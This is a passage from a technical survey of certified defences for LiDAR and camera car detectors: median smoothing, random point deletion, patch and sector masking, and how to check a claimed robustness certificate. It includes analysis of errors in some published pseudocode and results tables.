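Now suppose someone alters the scan. Let R be the total Euclidean size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of all squared coordinate changes. To bound the new median, consider the set of scans on which g is below some value y, and let a be the probability that a noisy copy of X falls in that set. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a shift of length R raises this probability most if the set is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. Along the direction of the shift, the noise is a normal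 variable with standard deviation σ. A half-space of probability a therefore has its boundary at σ·Φ⁻¹(a) from the centre, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The shift moves the boundary a distance R further out relative to the noise, so the new probability is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + R/σ).

Setting this equal to q and solving for a gives the percentile shift:

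a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − R/σ).

The q-th percentile on the altered scan is at least the a-th percentile on the original, where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − R/σ). The upper bound has the same form, with a plus sign in place of the minus. For the median, q = 0.5, so the lower percentile is Φ(−R/σ).

With σ = 0.25 m, moving 100 points by 2 cm each gives R = √100 · 0.02 = 0.2 m. The lower percentile is Φ(−0.8), so the new median score is no lower than about the 21st percentile of the original scores. If that percentile is 0.71, no such change can push the median below 0.71. Moving 1,000 points by 2 cm each gives R = 0.63 m, and the bound drops to about the 0.6th percentile. If all 30,000 points of a nuScenes scan move by 2 cm, the probability Φ(−R/σ) falls to about 10⁻⁴³, and no feasible number of runs can estimate a percentile that low.

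These figures assume that each point moves a straight-line distance of 2 cm. Under the displacement set with ε = 2 cm, each coordinate can change by 2 cm, so a point can move up to 3.5 cm. The bound for 100 points then drops from the 21st to the 8th percentile.

The exact percentiles are unknown, so the method estimates them from the sampled runs and allows for sampling error. With 1,000 runs, roughly the 172nd lowest score is a lower bound for the 21st percentile at 99.9% confidence. Bounding the 0.6th percentile at the same confidence takes at least 1,200 runs. With that many runs, the method has to use the lowest score as its bound, so one bad run would spoil the certificate.

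### Noise wider than a voxel

A larger σ allows larger changes but also moves more points out of their cells. The table shows this for points placed uniformly in 0.16 m pillars. The last two columns give the largest movement per point that 1,000 runs can certify at 99.9% confidence if every run finds the car.

| σ | Points that stay in their pillar | Largest movement, 100 points | Largest movement, 1,000 points |
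|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m | 81% | 0.5 cm | 0.16 cm |
| 0.05 m | 56% | 1.2 cm | 0.4 cm |
| 0.1 m | 28% | 2.5 cm | 0.8 cm |
| 0.25 m | 6% | 6.2 cm | 1.9 cm |
| 0.5 m | 1.6% | 12 cm | 3.9 cm |

Voxels with height limits lose even more points. At σ = 0.25 m, about 5% of points stay in their voxels at SECOND's original voxel size of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 m, and 0.1% at 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 m. The noise also turns a flat road into a layer of points about 1 m thick, while a car is only about 1.5 m high. Because these inputs differ so much from clean scans, the detector needs training on noisy ones. Finer grids generally improve accuracy on clean scans but have no obvious benefit if the noise is many cells wide.

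The proof remains valid however badly the noise scrambles the voxels, but the scrambling lowers the sampled scores or makes the scores and boxes more scattered, until the percentile bound no longer meets the requirement.

### Splitting a motion into small steps

COMMIT (Huang et al.) applies median smoothing to detectors that use a camera, a LiDAR sensor or both. It certifies their robustness when the car in front rotates about the vertical axis or shifts along the road.

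Smoothing can't cover a large rotation in one step. Suppose 1,000 points lie 1.5 m from the car's centre. A rotation of 30 degrees moves each of them 0.78 m, so R is about 25 m, or 98 times a σ of 0.25 m. But a rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so Huang and colleagues cut the range from −30 to 30 degrees into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees. They sample the detector at the start of each step and use the percentile shift to cover the rest of the step. Over 0.1 degrees, each point moves 2.6 mm, so R is 0.083 m and the percentile shifts to the 37th. The worst of the 600 bounds holds for the whole range.

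For a detector with two sensors, the noise has one standard deviation for pixel values, σₓ, and another for point coordinates, σₚ. Let Mₓ and Mₚ be the largest Euclidean changes in the image and the point cloud within a step. The percentile shift then uses

√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²)

in place of R/σ. This lets a user match the noise to each sensor, but the experiments used the same value for both: 0.25 for rotations and 0.5 for shifts. The printed proof reverses an inequality, but the theorem follows from the half-space argument above.

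Mₓ and Mₚ depend on every angle within a step, but the method evaluates only the two ends. It relies on a "fine partition assumption" that, within a small enough step, no two altered inputs differ by more than the inputs at the ends. Huang and colleagues say this is hard to prove. They tested it on images from six places by comparing random pairs of angles within windows of 0.06 degrees, and found no violation. However, the steps in the certificate are 0.1 degrees wide, and the test didn't include point clouds.

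For a fixed list of points that rotates rigidly, the assumption is easy to prove. A point at distance r from the axis moves 2r·sin(Δ/2) when the angle changes by Δ, and this distance grows with Δ up to 180 degrees. A new LiDAR scan of the rotated car is different, because a beam that misses the edge of the car hits whatever is behind it. If that surface is 5 m further away, this beam alone makes R at least 5 m, or 20 times σ. The beam could also miss the car only at angles in the middle of a step, and checking the two ends would not detect this. Anyone reusing the method should check how the code generates the altered scans and pairs their points.

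Sampling at the midpoint of each grid step would halve R for a rigid motion, because no angle would be more than half a step from a sample. In the example, this raises the bound from the 37th to the 43rd percentile with no extra computation.

### Sample counts and confidence

Each step uses 1,000 noisy runs, so certifying one scene takes 600,000 runs for the rotation and 500,000 for the shift, which has 500 steps of 1 cm. Huang and colleagues require 95% confidence that the bounds for all steps hold at once, so they divide the allowed 5% failure probability among the steps. With the rotation's 600 steps, the lowest percentile that 1,000 runs can bound is about 0.9%.

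The IoU certificate uses a lower and an upper bound for each of the seven box parameters, or 14 bounds per step, but the pseudocode divides the allowed failure probability only by the number of steps. A union bound over all of them then guarantees only that the total failure probability is at most 70%. Dividing by 14 as well fixes this and raises the lowest usable percentile only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

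The pseudocode's choice of ranks is a more serious problem. A safe lower bound on a percentile requires a sample somewhat below the estimated position. If α is the failure probability, as the division by the number of steps implies, the printed search picks one above it. In the rotation example, it would return about the 428th lowest score instead of the 313th. The upper bound has the reverse error. The pseudocode also returns an IoU of infinity when the upper bound can't be certified, which would pass a later test for "at least 0.5". The published figures are sound only if the code avoids these errors.

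### Results for five detectors

Huang and colleagues generated their data with CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained the detectors on 3,500 frames from one simulated town, adding Gaussian noise during training, and tested them on another 1,500. The certification set has 62 scenes for each motion, recorded at 15 places in the same town. The scenes differ in the colour of the car in front and in whether buildings and pedestrians are present. Every detector found the car correctly in all unaltered scenes.

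MonoCon uses only the camera, and SECOND uses only LiDAR. The other three detectors use both, and CLOCs combines the outputs of a camera detector with those of SECOND. The first table, from the AAAI 2025 version of the paper, gives the percentage of scenes certified under rotation. The thresholds are a score of at least 0.8 and a 3D IoU of at least 0.5.

| Detector | Score, ±10° | Score, ±20° | Score, ±30° | IoU, ±10° | IoU, ±20° | IoU, ±25° | IoU, ±30° |
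|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SECOND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | 88.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| FocalsConv | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second table gives the results when the distance to the car varies from 10 m to 11 m or from 10 m to 15 m.

| Detector | Score, to 11 m | Score, to 15 m | IoU, to 11 m | IoU, to 15 m |
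|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 64.5 | 27.4 | 41.9 | 0 |
| SECOND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | 67.7 | 61.3 | 79.0 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | 54.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | 100 | 85.5 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues also tried 6,000 angles, one every 0.01 degrees, and the smoothed detector's score fell below 0.8 in every scene, so SECOND's 0% for the score does not come from a loose bound. Much of the 0% result is due to the 0.8 threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, they certified SECOND's score in all scenes up to 25 degrees and in 62.9% at 30 degrees. A vehicle that accepts boxes with scores of 0.5 would therefore get a useful certificate for the score from the same runs.

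The certified IoU rate for SECOND drops from 100% at 20 degrees to 0% at 25 degrees. The certificate is loose at 25 degrees, since the IoU stayed above 0.5 in 96.8% of scenes in the search over angles. This is probably partly due to the hull bound described earlier. The 100% figure is uncertain because a separate table in the paper's 2024 version, covering 15 of the same scenes, gives SECOND a certified IoU rate of 0% at 10 degrees, even for an IoU threshold of 0.3. The two tables contradict each other if they describe the same setup.

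Paint colour doesn't move any points, so scenes that differ only in colour give a LiDAR-only detector the same geometry. If pedestrians stand in the same places for each colour, only about 38 of the 62 scenes are distinct.

Huang and colleagues summarize the rotation results as certified detection in all scenes and a certified IoU in 53.2% of them. These two figures come from different detectors. FocalsConv reached 100% for the score but 0% for the IoU, while CLOCs reached 50% for the score and 53.2% for the IoU. A vehicle needs both certificates for the same box. For CLOCs at 30 degrees, the score certificate holds in 31 scenes and the IoU certificate in 33, so both hold in between 2 and 31 scenes.

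The score certificate also does not guarantee the car's location, because the pseudocode takes the highest score of any box of the right class. A confident box around a different car would satisfy it.

The 99.7% for MVX-Net must be an error. No whole number of scenes out of 62 gives that percentage, and the search over angles had already found scores below 0.8 in 6.5% of the scenes.

Under rotation, the certified IoU rates fall to 0 at a threshold of about 0.6, so no detections are certified at KITTI's 0.7 threshold for cars.

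More noise helped some detectors and harmed others. The table compares the percentage of scenes with a certified score under rotations of up to 30 degrees.

| Detector and score threshold | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MonoCon, 0.8 | 75.8 | 30.7 |
| SECOND, 0.5 | 62.9 | 21.0 |
| CLOCs, 0.8 | 50.0 | 79.0 |
| FocalsConv, 0.8 | 100 | 100 |

Smoothing also changed how well the detectors withstood the search over angles. Without smoothing, CLOCs kept its score above 0.8 in every scene at angles up to 20 degrees, but in only 3.2% of scenes at 30 degrees. With smoothing, it did so in 50% of scenes at both 20 and 30 degrees. A smoothed detector can therefore be worse than the original on small changes and better on large ones.

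### Matching boxes between runs

Taking a median requires one number from every run, but a detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order vary. Huang and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they certify only the car in front. For scenes with several objects, they refer to Chiang and colleagues' method of aligning boxes.

Taking the highest-scoring box from every run can combine different cars. Suppose there are three cars and the noise decides which one scores highest.

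| Car | Centre x, y | Runs in which it scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m, 0 m | 40% |
| B | 20 m, 3 m | 30% |
| C | 30 m, −3 m | 30% |

The median x is 20 m and the median y is 0 m, so the smoothed detector reports a car where there is none. Assigning boxes to fixed regions of the ground before taking medians reduces this risk, but a box near the edge of a region may then change region from run to run.

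Headings wrap around at ±π, so if half of the runs return 3.10 rad and the other half −3.10 rad, the interval between the percentiles covers nearly the whole circle even though the headings are almost the same. The method should therefore measure headings relative to a fixed direction near the expected one.

Some runs find no box. The method must still assign them a value, such as infinity, and keep them in the ranking. If R/σ is 0.8, the upper bound uses the 79th percentile, so it stays finite as long as no more than about 21% of the runs miss the car. The proof doesn't hold for code that drops these runs, because the share of dropped runs can change when the points move.

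For displaced points, a single pass/fail test on each run avoids both the matching and the hull bound. Let g be 1 if the run returns a box with the right class, a high enough score and an IoU of at least τ with the true box, and 0 otherwise. If g is 1 in 99% of runs on the original scan, it is 1 in at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − 0.8) ≈ 94% of runs on any scan with R/σ of at most 0.8. This bound covers score, class and overlap together, and it includes NMS. But it only bounds the detector's success rate on noisy scans. It doesn't guarantee that the median box, which a smoothed detector would return, fits the car.

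### The detector that the certificate covers

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed detector, which adds noise and takes a median for every scan. If the vehicle runs the original network once per scan, the certificate doesn't apply to that network, even though the weights are the same. Liu and colleagues avoid this limitation by sampling the unmodified detector, but they cover random perturbations instead of worst-case ones.

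The smoothed detector runs the base detector once on each noisy copy. At PointPillars' 16.2 ms per pass, 100 copies take 1.6 s, so keeping up with a sensor that delivers ten scans per second would take about 16 graphics cards working in parallel. Certification takes much longer but happens before deployment. At the same speed, the 600,000 runs needed to certify one scene against rotation would take 2.7 hours, and all 62 scenes would take about a week.

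The theorem bounds the true median, and the median of 100 copies is also only an estimate of it. A certifier can allow for this by certifying a lower percentile, such as the 35th, because the median of 100 copies has a less than 1% chance of falling below the true 35th percentile. With R/σ = 0.8, this means using the 12th percentile of the original scores instead of the 21st. The guarantee then covers the number the vehicle's software computes, except for that small chance on each scan.

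### Deleting points at random

Gaussian noise gives no certificate against added or deleted points, because it doesn't change the number of points. Random deletion handles both changes. Each run keeps only a random part of the scan, so if a few points are added, the run usually contains none of them.

*PointGuard* (Hongbin Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) uses this idea to classify single objects. It draws many small random subsets of the points, classifies each one and returns the most common class. It certifies that this class will not change if an attacker adds, deletes or modifies no more than a certain number of points.

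The same reasoning works for the median of a detector's output. Suppose each run keeps every point independently with probability ρ, and an attacker adds t points anywhere in the scan. With probability β = (1 − ρ)ᵗ, the run keeps none of them, and the thinned scan then has exactly the same distribution as a thinned copy of the original. If a is the probability that g falls below y on the original scan, the probability on the altered scan is at most βa + 1 − β. Setting this to 0.5 shows that the new median is at least the percentile

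1 − 1/(2β)

of the original outputs, provided that β exceeds 0.5. If the attacker deletes t points instead, the original scan is the one with extra points, and the same argument gives the percentile β/2. With ρ = 10% and three points, the median can fall to the 31st percentile after an addition and to the 36th after a deletion. The positions of the points don't matter, so the certificate covers a point that appears 40 m away as easily as one that appears on the car.

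The table shows the most points that 1,000 runs could cover at 99.9% confidence if every run found the car.

| Share of points kept | Points left on a car with 100 points | Most points added | Most points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 40 |
| 5% | 5 | 13 | 83 |
| 1% | 1 | 68 | 426 |

A car with 100 points cannot reach the limits in the last two rows. When each run keeps 5% of the points, about 6 of the 1,000 runs contain none of the car's points. When each run keeps 1%, about 366 contain none. Cars with many points tolerate stronger thinning, so nearby cars are easier to certify than distant ones.

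Moving one point counts as a deletion plus an addition, so smoothing with random deletion certifies against large changes to a few points. Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies against small changes to many points. Neither method certifies against an error of several centimetres in all 30,000 points of a scan.

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the sampling error. It uses a hash function to divide the points into fixed groups, classifies each group and takes a vote. An added or deleted point changes only one group, so the certificate is deterministic. A detector could similarly take the median of the groups' outputs. With 21 groups, adding or deleting t points moves the median by at most t ranks, so up to 10 points could be certified if all groups found the car. But each group would contain only about 5 of a car's 100 points.

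Both published methods certify classifiers, and nobody appears to have published a random-deletion certificate for a LiDAR detector. A detector has a harder task because it must find a car among the points of a whole street, while a classifier is given a single object with all of its points. Experiments have yet to establish whether detectors trained on heavily thinned scans can do this reliably enough.

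## Masking parts of the scan, as certified image detectors do

Unlike smoothing, masking certifies a detector against arbitrary changes to any number of points, as long as they all lie in one bounded region. Researchers developed it for camera images, where an attacker can print a pattern and stick it on an object or a wall. This adversarial patch can give the pixels it covers any values, but it leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

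A defender can fix a set of masks in advance so that at least one mask completely covers the patch wherever it is. Each mask replaces the pixels under it with a constant. If a mask covers the patch, the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the detector returns the same boxes. A verifier therefore only has to run the detector on the clean image once per mask and check the resulting boxes, without computing bounds on any layer.

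### DetectorGuard

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) was the first certified defence against patches that hide objects from a detector. It limits how many features a patch can change, rather than masking the image. An ordinary detector runs alongside a second network that estimates whether there is any object at each location. Each feature in the second network depends on only 33 × 33 pixels, and neighbouring features are about 8 pixels apart, so a patch of 32 × 32 pixels can change at most 8 × 8 of the 48 × 48 features. The network raises negative evidence for each class to 0 before summing it over windows of 8 × 8 features, so the most a patch can do to hide an object is reduce the evidence from the features it changes to 0.

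The certificate follows from this limit. For every patch position, the verifier sets the affected evidence to 0 and recomputes the map of likely objects. The proof succeeds if the ordinary detector finds the object in the clean image and a cluster of high values remains inside the object's true box for every patch position.

At run time, the system erases the high values inside each box from the ordinary detector and raises an alarm if a large cluster remains. For a certified object, it always either returns a box that overlaps the object or raises an alarm. Any overlap counts, and the box may have the wrong class.

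Xiang and Mittal used YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector and certified 30.6% of the objects in KITTI's camera images when the patch was far from the object, 10.9% when it was close and 2.1% when it was on the object. The 2.1% figure is low partly because 44.6% of the objects are smaller than the patch. False alarms occurred on 1.7% of clean images, which at ten images per second would be about one every six seconds if they were independent.

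### ObjectSeeker

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it masks one side and then the other and runs the detector each time, which gives 120 masked images. If a line doesn't cross the patch, masking the side that contains the patch removes it completely. The defender doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape to do this, but the certificate depends on both because the verifier has to check every position of a stated patch.

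The detector also runs on the unmasked image. Its boxes there are called base boxes, and an attacker may control all of them. The merging rule has two steps:

1. Delete a masked-image box if a base box of the same class covers more than a share ω of it. The default is ω = 0.6.
2. Group the remaining masked-image boxes that overlap strongly, and return one box that encloses each group, along with all base boxes.

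The verifier has to show that this rule can't discard a good box. Let g be the object's true box and b a box of the right class from an image whose mask covers the patch. If a base box deletes b, it overlaps b by more than ω·|b|, where |b| is the area of b. At most |b∖g| of that overlap, the area of b outside g, can lie outside the object. The base box therefore covers more than the share

(ω·|b| − |b∖g|) / |g|

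of the object. If b survives the first step, it covers at least as much, and enclosing it in a larger box can't reduce the coverage. The object is certified if, for every patch position, some mask that covers the patch gives a box for which this number exceeds a required coverage T. A box that fits the car exactly guarantees 60% coverage. One that is 1.1 m too far forward on a 3.9 m car guarantees only 32%.

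The table shows results with the YOLOR detector and a square patch covering 1% of the image. Certified recall is the share of all labelled objects that the proof covers. Xiang and colleagues set the score threshold so that the detector finds 80% of the objects in clean images (60% for COCO), and used T = 0, so any overlap is enough. DetectorGuard's figures for KITTI are lower than those above because the patch is larger and the detector is different.

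| Dataset | Defence | Average precision (without defence) | Certified, patch far away | Certified, patch close | Certified, patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0% (94.3%) | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| Pascal VOC | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% (94.3%) | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6% (70.3%) | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 69.3% (70.3%) | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
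| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 93.0% (93.2%) | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% (93.2%) | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

Certified recall for a patch anywhere in the image equals the value in the last column, because a patch on the object is the hardest case. Certified recall is also lower when averaged over all values of T from 0 to 1 than at T = 0. On Pascal VOC, the average is 34.5% for distant patches, 25.7% for close ones and 4.35% for patches on the object.

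A box that covers the whole image also satisfies a coverage requirement, as Xiang and colleagues point out. They therefore built a second version that certifies IoU, but only for patches far from the object. It uses IoU in the merging rule, with ω = 0.8, for boxes that are well away from the mask. Let B be the area that b and g share, A the part of g outside b, and C the part of b outside g. The returned box then has an IoU with the object of at least

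(ω·B − (1 − ω)·C) / (A + B + C).

At an IoU threshold of 0.5, this version certified 48.3% of the objects in Pascal VOC and 37.8% in COCO. KITTI's threshold of 0.7 for cars would allow little error. Even if b has the car's exact size and heading, it can be at most 23 cm off lengthwise or 9 cm off sideways.

### Later work on patches

Research since then has mostly dealt with classifiers, which return one label per image. *CrossCert* (2024) defines the two kinds of guarantee in use. Certified recovery means that no allowed patch changes the label. Certified detection means that any patch that does change the label triggers a warning, so "detection" here refers to the attack, not to objects. DetectorGuard's alarm resembles certified detection, while ObjectSeeker aims for certified recovery.

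*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for recovery. The earlier method, PatchCleanser, masks the image in two rounds and can take n² runs for n masks, while CertMask takes n runs in one round, using masks that cover each patch position several times. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images that the classifier gets wrong or for which its predictions differ across the masked versions. *MRCert* (2026) certifies recovery for images that already carry a patch, which matters because a deployed system never receives the clean version.

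Newer defences for object detectors are tested against attacks but not certified. *DisPatch* (2025) regenerates the image with a diffusion model to replace the patch with harmless content, and *AdROD* (2026) generates an ensemble of detectors so that a patch made for one is less likely to fool the others. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares nine uncertified defences with two certified ones. Under one attack with one to three patches, the best uncertified defences kept average precision above 80% and outperformed the certified ones, but a different attack might defeat them. arXiv appears to hold no certified successor to ObjectSeeker, though one may have appeared elsewhere.

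### Sectors instead of squares

Masking a LiDAR scan like an image, by deleting all the points inside a square in the bird's-eye view, fails against spoofing. In a spoofing attack, the attacker sends light pulses into the sensor to create false returns. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, many vehicles' sensors record only the strongest return for each laser pulse. A false point 10 m ahead can therefore replace a real return from a car 20 m ahead, and deleting the false point does not restore the real one.

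A square mask around the false point removes it but doesn't restore the car's return. The masked scan differs from the clean scan with the same mask, so the proof fails. Real objects cause the same problem because they block beams that would have reached the scene behind them.

All the points that change lie in the same directions from the sensor. A sector mask removes every point whose azimuth, the horizontal angle of its beam, lies in a given range. When it covers the attacked directions, it deletes the false points and any remaining real returns there, so the attacked and clean scans become identical. It also works against attacks that make points vanish. The attack in *You Can't See Me* (2022) leaves a gap along its entire angle, which the sector mask covers.

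A square mask big enough to contain a sector would be useless, because a 10° sector that extends 70 m ahead needs a square with sides of about 70 m, which covers 87% of the area in which PointPillars looks for cars in KITTI. Square masks suit only changes that leave the beams behind them intact, such as faulty software altering stored points in one area.

If the altered points must come from a real object at least 10 m away, the mask can keep everything closer than 10 m and delete only the rest of the sector. This shorter mask isn't safe against spoofing, because a strong false return from farther away can replace a real return from nearby.

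### How much a mask hides

Suppose the attacker controls a 10° window, and a mask starts every 5° around the sensor. The window can start up to 5° after the start of the previous mask, so each mask has to be 15° wide to ensure that one of them covers the whole window. A full turn then takes 72 masks. In general, covering any window of width a with masks that start every s degrees takes 360/s masks of width a + s.

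To certify a car against a window in any direction, a verifier runs the detector on each of the 72 masked scans. The detector must output a box that passes the merging condition on all 72, because most window positions lie under only one mask.

A 4 m car seen side-on at 20 m spans about 11°, so a single 15° mask can cover it completely. Even if the masks are placed so that none covers the whole car, one of them leaves at most 25 cm visible. Only five or six masks touch the car, but they are enough to make the certificate fail. At 10 m the car spans about 23°, and a mask over its middle leaves 68 cm visible at each end, so the detector would have to recognize the car from these two pieces.

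The table shows the distance from which a window or a mask in the worst position hides an object completely.

| Object | Width seen by the sensor | Hidden by a 10° window from | Hidden by a 15° mask from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.6 m | 3.4 m | 2.3 m |
| Car from behind | 1.6 m | 9.1 m | 6.1 m |
| Car from the side | 4 m | 23 m | 15 m |
| Lorry from the side | 12 m | 69 m | 46 m |

The third column gives a limit that applies to every defence that uses a single scan, not just masking. If the attacker controls all the beams that could reach a car, the scan can look exactly like one of an empty road, and any detector must give the same answer for both. Only other information, such as a camera image or an earlier scan, can reveal the car.

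At distances between those in the last two columns, the mask hides the whole object but the window leaves part of it visible. A smaller spacing reduces this loss but requires more runs. The times below include one run on the complete scan and assume 16.2 ms per pass, which Lang and colleagues measured for PointPillars. That detector processes only the area ahead of the vehicle, so one that covers all 360 degrees would be slower.

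| Spacing | Mask width | Masked scans | Time per scan | Side-on car hidden from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 11° | 360 | 5.8 s | 21 m |
| 5° | 15° | 72 | 1.2 s | 15 m |
| 10° | 20° | 36 | 0.6 s | 11 m |
| 30° | 40° | 12 | 0.2 s | 5.5 m |

At a spacing of 5°, processing ten scans per second would take about 12 graphics cards. The runs are independent, so they parallelize well. Xiang and colleagues reduced ObjectSeeker's time per image from 771 to 117 ms by using eight cards instead of one.

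Masking certifies cars more easily when the attacker has to stay away from them. In the example at 20 m, any attack window more than 5° from the car lies under a mask that covers none of the car, so the detector only has to find the complete car in a scan with a gap elsewhere. An attack in such a window could still hide the car from an unprotected detector. One PointPillars output depends on an area 23.5 m wide, so false points almost 12 m to the side of the car can affect its box.

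### How wide real attacks are

Published measurements roughly support the 10° example for spoofing with a single laser. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports a horizontal window of 8° and at most 60 reliable false points, and notes that better equipment could produce more. *Navigating Threats* gives a typical window of about 10° and describes injection over the full 360° as infeasible.

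Other attacks aren't confined to one sector. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) uses radio signals instead of light and reports more than 16,000 false points, which form a ring around the sensor. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes a jamming attack that gives nearly every pulse false returns and makes the scan almost random. No set of masks can remove such an attack and leave a usable scan.

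*A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that newer sensors, which fire several lasers at once, are much harder to spoof. Some also vary the timing of their pulses to recognize their own returns, but this doesn't stop every attack.

A masking certificate should therefore state the window's width and the sensor it was measured on. If the window were 30° wide instead of 10°, the masks would have to be 35° wide at the same spacing, and they could hide a side-on car 6.3 m or more away. Defending against two attackers in different directions requires pairs of masks, which raises the number of masked scans from 72 to 2,628.

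ObjectSeeker tested two patches on 200 images and certified 5.1% of the objects when the patches could lie on them. The check covered one in 2,500 possible pairs of patch positions, so the true figure could be lower.

Like ObjectSeeker, the defender can avoid fixing the window's width in advance. For a detector that covers only the 90° ahead of the vehicle, a cut every 5° gives 34 masked scans, each with everything to the left or right of one cut removed. For a full 360° scan, each mask has to lie between two cuts, so 72 cut directions give 5,112 masks.

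### Detecting objects in masked scans

Masking needs no relaxation of voxelization, sparse convolution or NMS, because the verifier runs the detector on real scans and uses only its final boxes. The certificate is deterministic as long as the detector is. It assumes that the vehicle's software produces the same boxes from a masked scan as the verifier did. If the detector samples points from overfull pillars at random, it should reset the random seed to the same value before each run. This is enough here because the masked scans contain the same points in the same order.

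A detector that merges points from several scans has to mask each scan by its original beam angles first, because the vehicle may have turned between scans. A detector with an internal memory can carry over the effect of false points from an earlier scan, even if the current one is perfectly masked. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on LiDAR detectors, tests such a memory in a detector that processes each sensor rotation in sectors. This design would suit sector masks, but the proof would also have to cover the contents of the memory.

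*ATLAS* also reports that detectors with higher accuracy on clean scans are often more vulnerable to injected points. This weakness doesn't affect a masking certificate, because the run that supplies the good box contains no injected points. However, the certificate depends on how well the detector handles missing points. Chandorkar and colleagues found that detectors on nuScenes, which has sparse 32-beam scans, were fragile when an attack removed points. Training on scans with random sectors removed would probably help, since ordinary training data may contain no scans with an empty 15° sector.

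The certificate condition does not limit extra boxes, and each of the 72 masked scans can add some. If one masked scan in 100 contained a new false box, a vehicle taking ten scans per second would get about seven false boxes per second before merging. ObjectSeeker reduces this problem with a stricter score threshold on masked images. In its settings for KITTI, a threshold of 0.5 on the original image corresponds to 0.9 on the masked ones. This kept the loss in average precision to 0.3 percentage points, but a car that scores 0.85 on a masked scan no longer counts towards the certificate. A planner could also wait until a box appears in three successive scans, but the car would then need a certificate for each scan.

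Instead of adding boxes, the system could raise an alarm and slow the vehicle down if it detects a car in a masked scan but not in the complete one. This avoids sending large or misplaced boxes to the planner, but the guarantee is weaker, and an attacker could trigger the alarm on purpose.

Masking also can't distinguish a fake car from a real one. If false points form a car in one sector, its box disappears when a mask covers that sector, but so would a real car's. Other defences look for physical differences. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) checks whether the area behind an object lacks returns, as it should behind a solid object, and describes its method as effective up to 10 m. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023) trains a small network to judge from individual pillars or voxels whether an object is real.

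Splitting the scan into groups and taking a vote, as *PointCert* does for classifiers, doesn't suit this kind of attack either. Its hash function would scatter 60 false points over nearly all of 21 groups. Grouping by azimuth would confine them to one or two groups, but most cars would also appear in only one or two, so those cars could never win a vote. A mask removes one sector and keeps the rest of the scene together, which gives the detector a better chance of finding the car.

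arXiv appears to hold no certified masking method for a LiDAR detector either, although all the parts exist. A first experiment would need no new verifier, only a detector trained on scans with gaps and 73 runs for each test scan.

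## Checking a claimed certificate against attacks and the deployed code

Someone who receives a certificate can test much of it without repeating the proof. The first step is to check its scope, because that determines which altered scans count as counterexamples.

### List what the proof covers

A reviewer can go through the stages from the range crop to NMS, plus any preprocessing such as merging earlier frames, and write down how the proof treats each one.

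| Treatment | Typical case | What the certificate then covers |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the proof | 2D backbone | Every allowed scan |
| Frozen | Cell assignment computed once, before the points move | Only scans that leave the stage's result unchanged |
| Replaced | Dense layers in place of submanifold ones | The replacement, unless someone proves that the outputs agree |
| Left out | NMS | Intermediate outputs, not the final boxes |

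The workarounds also fit this table. A feature-level certificate leaves out every stage before its layer, smoothing replaces the detector with a smoothed one, and masking covers only changes inside one window.

The list may not match the software, so it needs a test. One test is to move a point on the object across a cell wall, within the allowed radius, run the deployed detector and record the output of every layer. A recorded value outside the verifier's interval for it means that the bounds are wrong or that the proof concerns a different network. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, makes this comparison automatically. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes 26 networks trained to hide 206 planted counterexamples from ordinary attacks. Tests on these networks exposed bugs in the established verifiers alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

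### Attack the detector inside the certified set

A deterministic certificate is wrong if the deployed detector loses the object on even one allowed scan. The competition's rules are a good model for checking such a counterexample. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026 the organizers checked inputs without tolerance and ran every network in one fixed software version. Counterexamples whose outputs violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 went into a separate category and could not overturn another tool's proof. For LiDAR, a checker should save the altered points as the 32-bit numbers that the detector reads, confirm that no coordinate moved by more than ε, and run the complete deployed code.

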